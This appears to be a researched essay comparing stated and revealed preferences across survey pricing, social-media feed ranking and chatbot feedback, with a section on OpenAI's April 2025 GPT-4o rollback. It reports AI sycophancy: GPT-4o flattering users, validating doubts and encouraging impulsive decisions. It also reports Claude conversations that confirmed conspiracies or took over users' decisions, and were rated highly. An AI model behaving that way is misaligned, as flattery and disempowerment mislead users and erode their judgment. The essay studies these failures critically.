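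CardinalPrefs let people name any amount they liked, a format the panel had advised against. Arrow and colleagues expected the answers to be "erratic and biased", partly because people rarely have to price the things they are asked about, and partly because they can make a point by overstating the amount without having to pay it. Labelers have little reason to exaggerate, but pricing a better paragraph is unfamiliar. They may also lose track of their budgets. The five labelers priced an average of about 5,000 pairs each, so offering $2 a pair would have meant promising $10,000.

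Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) note that the single yes-or-no question dominates the field but yields limited information, which can make estimates imprecise and unreliable. A developer who switched to this format would probably need many more responses.

### Does the price rise with the size of the good?

The most damaging objection to these surveys is that people seem to offer about the same amount no matter how much they would get for it. Arrow and colleagues describe a study by Desvousges and colleagues, who asked different groups what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The average was as high for saving 2,000 birds as for saving 20,000 or 200,000. Critics concluded that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause.

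Defenders of the surveys blamed the wording of the question. It described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so people may have thought of both as tiny losses. In the Exxon Valdez survey, people who expected another spill to do more damage would pay more to prevent it, and people who doubted the plan would work would pay less. Carson and colleagues offer this as evidence that the prices depend on what people think they are buying. This evidence is weaker than a test that randomly assigns the size of the spill, because people who care more about the coast may also expect more damage.

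*Contingent Valuation Surveys* counts more than 30 such tests that used independent samples, in reply to critics who had said there were few. The results are not always clear. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their main analysis did not clearly show whether people would pay more to prevent larger ones. The economist Jerry Hausman, a critic since the 1990s, called contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012, as the OECD notes in its review of the controversy.

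This matters for chatbots because Whitfill and Slocum's method requires prices that grow in proportion to the improvement. To check that the numbers make sense, they show one pair with a high price (6.34) and one with a low price (0.13). The rejected answer in the first pair is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, so nearly any scale would have separated the two pairs. A harder test would ask some labelers to price correcting one wrong dose in a table and others to price correcting ten.

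### Saying and paying

CardinalPrefs labelers never had to pay the prices they named. The gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay is called hypothetical bias. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that measured both for the same products and found that stated prices were on average 21% higher than real ones. It also found that asking people directly for a price produced less bias than inferring it from their choices among products. This is contrary to the usual view in marketing and somewhat favorable to CardinalPrefs.

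Estimates of the bias vary. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 valuation studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. But Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025), in *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ*, found no significant overstatement among more than 2,100 investors in Germany and France.

A uniform bias would be harmless for training a chatbot. If every price were 21% too high, every score gap would be 21% too large, and the same version would still be best. Arrow and colleagues also report that market researchers have found surveys better at measuring relative demand than absolute demand. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias for more valuable products. Suppose version A offers one improvement worth $10, and version B offers six worth $2 each. B is better, by $12 to $10. If labelers overstate the large improvement by 40% and the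 small ones by 10%, A appears better, by $14 to $13.20.

Researchers often try to reduce the bias by warning people about it before they answer. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined 12 studies that measured whether such warnings work. Three found that they do, and four had mixed results.

Another option is to make people pay. In a method named after the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, a person names a price for a product and the researcher draws another at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the person must buy at the drawn price. Otherwise they can't buy. People do best by naming what the product is worth to them. Someone who values it at $3 but names $5 may have to buy it for $4, and if they name $2, they may miss a chance to get it for $2.50.

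Whitfill and Slocum say that real payments are hard to arrange for language models. One obstacle is that labelers have to read both answers before they can price the difference, and by then they have the better one. A developer could get around this by selling a month's access to one version of the chatbot instead of another. But buyers would then be paying for a whole version, and in a month of ordinary use they might never ask the medical question on which the two versions differ most.

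## What people engage with on X and what they say they want

People scrolling through a social media feed use time they could have spent on something else, so their engagement (what they like, repost, reply to or linger over) is a revealed preference. The prices people put on a chatbot's answers in a survey are not, because they never have to pay them. Platforms also collect far more engagement data than survey answers. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or staying on it for at least two minutes. This kind of ranking relies on a response model in which people engage with what they want to see.

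Randomized experiments at Twitter seemed to support this model because people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with one that showed the newest posts first. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they also wanted to see the posts.

### Ten ranked posts and ten recent ones

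In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from their ranked feed without showing them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. Without this comparison, they couldn't tell whether angry posts in a ranked feed were there because of the ranking or because the user followed angry people. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like each one, answering yes, no or indifferent.

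Overall, people wanted the ranked posts slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political posts less than the recent political posts, by 0.18. Both differences are small. If the scores for the two sets of political posts followed bell curves of the same width, a random recent post would outscore a random ranked one only 55% of the time. Still, the political result is not what we would expect if time on the platform measured what people want.

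The ranked political posts expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, by 0.37. Across all ranked posts, political or not, readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had predicted that ranked posts would make people happier and less angry, because platforms want users to come back.

The participants came from an online work platform and were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a large national survey, so the averages may not hold for all users.

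### A feed rebuilt from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each post a score of 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept each person's ten highest-scoring posts out of roughly twenty. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political groups.

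Most of the political change came from removing posts by the reader's opponents. The new feed had less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side as before. Its effect on how readers felt about the two sides did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking.

With twenty posts and three possible scores, many posts tie, so the rule for breaking ties has a large effect on the feed. Milli and colleagues first broke ties at random. When they instead favored posts without hostility toward political opponents, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side. The researchers' rule produced that improvement, since people's answers had not distinguished between the tied posts.

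The small pool may also exaggerate the loss of opposing views. People might welcome civil posts from opponents, but Twitter had picked about half the posts for engagement, and few of them may have been civil. Alternatively, people may prefer their own political side even when they think about it, as Milli and colleagues suggest. This would differ from what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preferences showed them fewer.

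### Nineteen values and the For You feed

Asking people about every post takes a lot of work, so other researchers have asked about their values in general. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, achievement and caring. A language model trained on human judgments then labeled the values that posts expressed.

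The researchers took the posts from accounts each person followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed, which X ranks by algorithm. They call this effect *amplification*. The algorithm amplified posts about conformity to rules, societal security and tradition the most, and it made posts about caring, dependability and concern for other people less likely to appear.

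The researchers used a rank correlation to compare these patterns with what people said they cared about. It is 1 if two orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with people's stated values, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. For the values the algorithm amplified, the correlation was −0.15.

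| Correlation with a person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts people reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts people liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts people replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second, preregistered study, the correlation for amplification was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. This study replicated the difference between the parties but not the evidence that the algorithm works against Republicans' values.

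Amplification measures how the algorithm changes the mix of posts from followed accounts. That mix matches people's values fairly well before the algorithm changes it, so a negative correlation between amplification and a person's values doesn't mean that their whole feed conflicts with those values. The measure also leaves out posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. And someone who values caring most may not want to read posts about it. Milli and colleagues asked people about the posts themselves, which is more direct, and found a slight overall preference for the ranked ones.

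Participants thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did. The values they believed it amplified correlated at 0.16 with Republicans' own values and 0.03 with Democrats'. A platform that only asked users whether their feed reflected their values would have underestimated the mismatch.

### What a reply means

Likes and reposts fit people's stated values reasonably well. Replies fit them worst, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If we count each reply 27 times and every other response once, replies make up about two thirds of the total.

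Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop, especially for Democrats. A user argues with a post, the algorithm treats her reply as interest and shows her more posts like it, and she argues with those too. They have not tested this causally, and they have little evidence about individual replies. They had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, of which only about 65 would be replies if the share was 6.8%. Another possible explanation is that X may simply have more right-wing content, which Epstein mentioned to a reporter for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

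According to 404 Media, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, similarly wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had been the largest cause of people seeing posts designed to provoke them. X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight, which Bier said had cut such posts by an order of magnitude. Epstein and colleagues' data predate this change.

If Bier is right, X fixed much of the problem without asking anyone about their values. It kept using replies but changed the response model, so that a reply to a friend and a reply to a stranger no longer counted as equally good evidence of what someone wants to see. But even an angry reply is ambiguous, because some people enjoy arguing about politics or think it is worth their time, and others wish they could stop.

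### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this second kind of person mathematically. They compare her to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who judges by her behavior will refill the bowl, but she may be hoping someone takes it away.

In the model, a user has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and sees one post at a time. While she is interested, each post is worth v on average to her reflective self. After each post, she stays interested with probability q. Once she loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to her. Each post uses time that would be worth W elsewhere.

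The impulsive self likes any given post with probability p, and when it does, she moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. The reflective self can close the app only after a post that the impulsive self doesn't like. A visit therefore has two parts. She sees 1/(1 − q) posts on average while interested, then another p/(1 − p) because she can't stop. Her average utility for the visit is

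(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The reflective self chooses to open the app unless this quantity is negative. Suppose v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer, but harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |

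As p rises and the feed becomes harder to put down, engagement rises from 2 to 5 posts and the user's utility falls from 4 to 1. At p = 0.8, she sees 6 posts and her utility is zero. If p rises any further, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

The last two feeds in the table both average five posts per visit, but the second is worth seven times as much to her. More detailed records of visit length wouldn't tell them apart, because exchanging p and q doesn't change the probability of any visit length.

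Engagement can also mislead when users have no impulsive self. A series of long instructional videos may hold people's attention longer than one short video that answers their question. If p = 0, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 while lowering v from 3 to 1.5 lengthens the average visit from two posts to five but reduces its utility from 4 to 2.5.

### Data that would tell the feeds apart

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they are after a visit and comparing the answers with how long they stayed. In the example, visits of exactly ten posts have an average utility of −1.5 with the feed that is much harder to put down, and 14.5 with the one that stays interesting for longer. Most of a long visit to the first feed comes after the user has lost interest, while a user of the second was probably interested for most of the visit. A few thousand survey answers could therefore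 help a platform interpret a much larger set of engagement data.

A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. On average, the user wants to see two posts with the first of these feeds and four with the second, but she sees five with both. Minimizing regretted time would be a poor goal, though, because someone who never opens the app regrets none. Posts that are hard to stop reading may also be more valuable, so the best feed may still cause some regret.

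Behavior provides some useful evidence. People decide whether to visit a platform after reflection but may stay on impulse, so longer visits combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign. Return visits to a chatbot may be informative for the same reason. Another test is to insert reminders to take a break, which should shorten visits considerably if people are staying on impulse and have little effect otherwise.

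All these tests assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make this assumption, but no engagement data could show that it is correct. It seems right for someone who has decided to quit an app but keeps opening it, and less obviously right for someone who enjoys celebrity gossip and feels slightly ashamed of it. The model also leaves out mistaken beliefs, which were a problem with drivers' routes and could lead someone to click on a misleading headline.

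### What people think they should want

Surveys have their own bias, because people may give answers that make them look good (social desirability bias) or describe the person they would like to be. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) show that the wording of a question can matter a lot. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train two recommendation systems, which they tested on 6,488 other people.

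The systems recommended different articles to 2,504 people. Of those who received an "actual" recommendation, 52% chose to read it over a random article, compared with 40% of those who received an "ideal" one. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. People enjoyed the "actual" articles more, by 4.02 to 3.52 on a seven-point scale, but the "ideal" articles made them feel better off, by 3.91 to 3.20. People would also pay about 19% more for the "ideal" service.

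Both systems learned from stated preferences, and one predicted people's choices better than the other. The gap between what people say and what they do therefore depends partly on which question researchers ask. The benefits of the "ideal" system are also hard to interpret because they are self-reported too. A person who thinks she ought to read personal finance tips instead of a story about a paternity scandal may also think she ought to feel better off afterward.

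*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) tried to reduce this bias by having 20 young Americans design a news feed for an imaginary person. All of them had said they wanted high-quality news but had engaged with low-quality posts. The feeds they designed contained more reliable sources than one built for engagement, and the participants considered their own designs more satisfying. Designing a feed for someone else removes some of the pressure to look good, but it may encourage people to choose what they think others should read. The study also excluded people whose behavior matched their stated preferences, so its results can't show how common the gap is.

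*People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* reports a survey of 511 American adults, who said that divisive posts spread widely and shouldn't. But this is an opinion about what platforms should do for everyone, and a person can hold it and still want to read the posts.

Platforms record engagement continuously, but survey answers are scarce because few users respond and nobody could answer a question about every post. Many platforms therefore train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that including these predictions can make users more likely to stay, although engagement remains the main influence on rankings. The models can apply a few answers to many posts, but any bias in those answers carries over to the predictions.

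### Feeds ranked by declared values

General values are easier to collect than opinions about individual posts. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used Schwartz's 19 values to rank people's X feeds. In one experiment, they took each person's priorities from a questionnaire. In the other, people adjusted controls for the values and watched their feed change. The two experiments had 141 and 250 participants.

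Participants then saw the new feed next to X's original one, without labels, and had to say which reflected their values. They could tell the two apart, though this was harder when they had adjusted several values at once. Across 188 of these feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the original. The average Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of posts in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.06. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs.

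This is good evidence that people can describe their values in a form a ranking system can use. But people who recognize a feed may not want to read it every day, and testing whether they do would require having them use the new feed for weeks. Some of the same researchers have released a browser extension that does this kind of ranking. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein warns that it is not a cure-all and could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes.

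A feed can also change users' answers to later surveys. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects, so the result may be specific to X. But if a ranking changes people's opinions, a platform that asks users what they want after months of ranked posts is partly measuring its own algorithm's effect.

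## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: good user feedback, then withdrawal

Chatbot developers also collect data on what users click and how often they come back. In April 2025, this kind of data favored a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began to withdraw the new version three days after its release because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too much.

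### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains each update with several reward signals, which score answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations.

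Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, has expert staff talk to the model, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the current version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. One candidate for the April 2025 update, which employees called HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

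The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it praised users extravagantly and its replies were too geared toward prolonging conversations. OpenAI wrote that some testers found the model "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release process included no test for it, and the company released HH because users had responded well.

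OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Complaints began at once. When someone jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also sycophantic, although less so than the April 25 version.

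The people who complained loudest may not have been typical users, so the backlash doesn't show that most people came to dislike the update. OpenAI withdrew it because the model didn't behave as the company wanted, and its posts give no figures on how opinion changed after the release.

### Several changes at once

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post on May 2, it offered a more cautious "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

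Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one under the original signals, and that two changes each shift the balance by 0.6 points toward flattery. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.4, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so testing each change separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to putting too much weight on exchanges users had liked. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a *Wall Street Journal* report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes another source of user data in GPT-4o's training. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers and recorded which they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on this data barely improved on internal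 tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena.

This makes it more plausible that user approval pushed GPT-4o toward flattery, and it suggests that replacing thumbs ratings with comparisons wouldn't solve the problem. But this evidence concerns the model's training in general. To measure the effect of the thumbs ratings in April, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without them, and it reports no such test in either of its posts.

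### Who clicks, and when

A thumbs-up is a rating on a two-point scale, and it has all the usual problems of ratings. It has the further problem that users choose whether to rate an answer. Delighted users click more often than satisfied ones, so a flattering answer can get more thumbs-ups than a candid one.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 600 |
| Share of satisfied users who click thumbs-up | 2% | 6% |
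| Share of dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down | 4% | 4% |
| Thumbs-up clicks | 14 | 36 |
| Thumbs-down clicks | 12 | 16 |
| Share of clicks that are positive | 54% | 69% |

The flattering answer satisfies fewer people but gets better feedback, so a developer who assumed the clicks represented all users would choose the wrong answer. OpenAI's posts don't give the share of users who click, so we can't tell how large this effect was in April.

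People also rate an answer before they know whether it has helped them. Someone who asks whether to send an angry message to her sister may like being told she is right, and realize only a week later that sending it was a mistake. She also does not see the candid answer she might have received instead. Thumbs ratings are probably more useful for finding obvious failures, since, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

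### Why people came back

HH did well even on return visits. These are a revealed preference, like engagement on social media, but in the two-selves model they are better evidence of what users value than the length of a visit, because people reflect before deciding to come back.

Reflection doesn't much help someone who is wrong about what she is getting. If she thinks a chatbot is impartial when it agrees with nearly everyone, she may decide after careful thought to go back for more advice. Her return shows that she expects it to be useful, not that it has been. People may also return because they have become dependent on a chatbot, or because its last answer didn't solve their problem.

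OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. MIT Media Lab reports that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but it is still a reason not to treat heavy use as evidence of benefit.

### What the testers noticed

The expert testers compared the model's behavior with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should act, which discourages sycophancy. Their judgments were considered statements about what the chatbot ought to do, rather than reports of which answers they enjoyed. Such judgments help users only if the standard reflects what is good for them and the testers apply it well.

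In this case, the testers noticed something that the user data did not show. Deciding whether developers should always trust their experts over their metrics would require knowing how often testers had objected to updates that turned out to be fine. The team that objected to HH had spent years making ChatGPT sound warmer, so it had no general dislike of friendliness.

### Do people rate flattery more highly?

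The incident alone can't establish that people prefer flattery, because HH differed from other versions in several ways. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of agreement on its own in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either agreed with the forum or took their side. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

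The table shows the estimated effect of a reply that took the person's side, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, with varied tone | Imagined dispute, with varied source | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

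People rated the agreeing replies higher and were more willing to come back, although the replies made them less inclined to repair the relationship. The replies may also have affected their behavior as well as what they reported. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received an agreeing one.

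In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants often described the agreeing chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and they mentioned objectivity about as often when the chatbot disagreed with them. So people don't seem to discount agreement as flattery, which helps explain why return visits can be misleading.

These experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable, whatever the person had done. Some participants may have been in the right, so part of the difference in ratings could reflect a reasonable dislike of unfair criticism. A chatbot that gently explained the other person's view might have scored better than the critical one. Cheng and colleagues also asked people whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did. The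 A/B tests of HH recorded actual visits but couldn't show that people came back because of the agreement.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in user feedback on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They sampled more than 500,000 interactions rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model then flagged conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over decisions that depend on their values. Examples include Claude confirming that a user is the target of a conspiracy, declaring a user's partner toxic, and writing every message a user sends in a romance.

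All three kinds of conversation had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated conversations, and this held across subjects. Users may therefore like answers that weaken their judgment. But these users chose to leave ratings, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply to the same message. Some may also have had good reasons to hand over a decision.

Sharma and colleagues also found some evidence of regret. They looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who sent a message the chatbot had written and then said "it wasn't me". Approval was well below average in conversations where users had acted against their values in this way, partly because the classifier used expressions of regret to identify these cases. The result for false beliefs is more informative. When users appeared to have adopted a false belief, approval was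 still above average, and most of them still expressed belief in it. People can't regret a mistake they haven't noticed, so asking them later wouldn't always correct the original rating.

Regret of this kind was rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their values, and 0.048% that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Both figures are probably too low, since few people would return to tell a chatbot that its advice had turned out badly.

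A reward model can be less prone to this bias than users' raw thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. It chose disempowering answers about as often as they appeared among the candidates, so it neither favored them, as users' ratings seemed to, nor discouraged them.

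### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behavior, even if the A/B tests looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try new versions before release and give direct feedback.

In August, OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about clicks or time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for. It would measure usefulness over the long term, and it began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. For major personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT would help people think through the question instead of giving them an answer.

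OpenAI also said it would keep tracking whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. HH had done well on daily returns, so this measure wouldn't have stopped the April update. It can also conflict with the goal of solving people's problems, since someone who gets what she needs in one visit may have no reason to come back the next day.

OpenAI kept training on user feedback. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That December, Schechner and colleagues reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for "better use of user signals" and wanted the company to top LM Arena. OpenAI told them that it had limited the influence of feedback in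 training and balanced it with expert review. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, published by the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they were wrong.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI restored the old one for paying subscribers. It later announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on February 13, 2026. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people, and many of them objected again. They had used the model for months, had tried its replacement and were willing to pay, so their preference is harder to dismiss than a quick thumbs-up. But we would expect the same preference from people who had become dependent on the model, and we cannot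 tell from their payments or protests how many of them had.

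## Choosing lotteries or describing one's taste: which tells an AI more

Users give a thumbs-up after they see a chatbot's answer, but an AI agent that shops or invests for someone needs information about her preferences before it acts. People usually provide this by writing an instruction. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. She didn't think to rule that out, although her past bookings might have shown that she avoids long layovers. Ellis and Huang ran an experiment to test whether an agent learns more from people's choices or from their instructions.

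### Thirteen choices and a written instruction

The 267 subjects, all adults living in the United States, first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. A few were easy because one lottery was clearly better. Others were harder, such as a 25% chance of $3.85 and a 75% chance of $1.90 against an even chance of $4.70 or $0.80. The screen also showed summary figures for each lottery, such as its average payment.

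While they could still see their choices, subjects wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They also decided whether the agent should receive the choices or the instruction. They then answered 13 new questions similar to the first ones. Ellis and Huang had Claude Opus 4.5 predict these answers, once from the earlier choices and once from the instruction.

At the end, the computer paid out one lottery from the second round, which either the subject or an agent had chosen. Both the instruction and the first 13 choices could therefore affect what a subject earned. Ellis and Huang call the instruction a stated preference, but because both formats had consequences, hypothetical bias can't explain the difference between them.

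| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
| Instruction the subject wrote | 71% |
| Instruction and choices together | 72% |
| Instruction Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| Expected-utility model fitted to those choices | 75% |

The choices beat the instructions by three points, which is less than half a question per person. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 5 points. Compared with knowing nothing about the subject (the first row of the table), the instructions added six points and the choices nine, so people conveyed a good deal in writing.

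The expected-utility model did as well as Claude, though it is much simpler. It assumes that the utility of a payment x is proportional to x^(1−ρ), where ρ measures aversion to risk, and estimates ρ from the 13 choices. Under this model, someone who takes $3 for certain over an 80% chance of $4 must have ρ above 0.22, and someone who takes a 50% chance of $5 over $2 for certain must have ρ below 0.24. Both questions were in the first round, so a person who gave both answers would have narrowed her ρ to between 0.22 and 0.24, if the model is right and she made no mistakes.

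This helps explain Ellis and Huang's other finding that the agent learned as much from two carefully selected choices as from the written instruction. But lotteries are an unusually favorable case. A developer has to know which two questions to ask, and that is much harder when people's tastes differ in more than one respect.

### The common-ratio test

Six of the 13 questions in each round tested whether people maximize expected utility. Two of them were:

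- $3 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4
- a 25% chance of $3, or a 20% chance of $4

The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. If we set the utility of winning nothing to 0, taking the certain $3 means u(3) > 0.8 u(4). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 u(3) > 0.2 u(4), so the same person should take the 25% chance of $3. Many people take the certain $3 but then take the 20% chance of $4. This pattern, the *common-ratio effect*, violates the independence axiom, as the Allais choices do.

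Ellis and Huang counted up to four violations per subject, including some in the opposite direction and some modeled on Allais's example. A quarter of subjects had none, and 23% had three or four. The accuracy figures below are estimates from a regression.

| Violations | Predicting from choices | Predicting from the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 77% |
| Four | 67% | 61% |

The gap may be wider in the second row because those preferences are harder to describe. A person who maximizes expected utility can describe her attitude to risk in a sentence. Someone who values certainty, but goes for the bigger prize when both options are long shots, needs a rule with conditions. If he just said "play it safe", he would mislead the agent about half of his choices. His record contains both kinds of choice, even if he has never noticed the pattern.

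The evidence for this is weak, though. Each violation worsened predictions from the instruction by about 1.2 points more than predictions from the choices, and that difference was only marginally significant. It is much clearer that people with more violations were harder to predict from either source.

Some violations may also be accidents. Suppose a woman maximizes expected utility, with u(3) = 10 and u(4) = 11.25, but chooses with logistic noise. The safer option's expected utility is higher by 1 in the first pair and by only 0.25 in the second, so she picks it 73% of the time in the first and 56% in the second. She shows the common-ratio effect 32% of the time and its reverse 15% of the time, although her underlying preferences satisfy the axiom.

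Economists disagree about how much of the common-ratio effect is noise. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reanalyzed 143 experimental designs and found the effect in 85 and its reverse in 15. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) asked 900 people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common-ratio preference.

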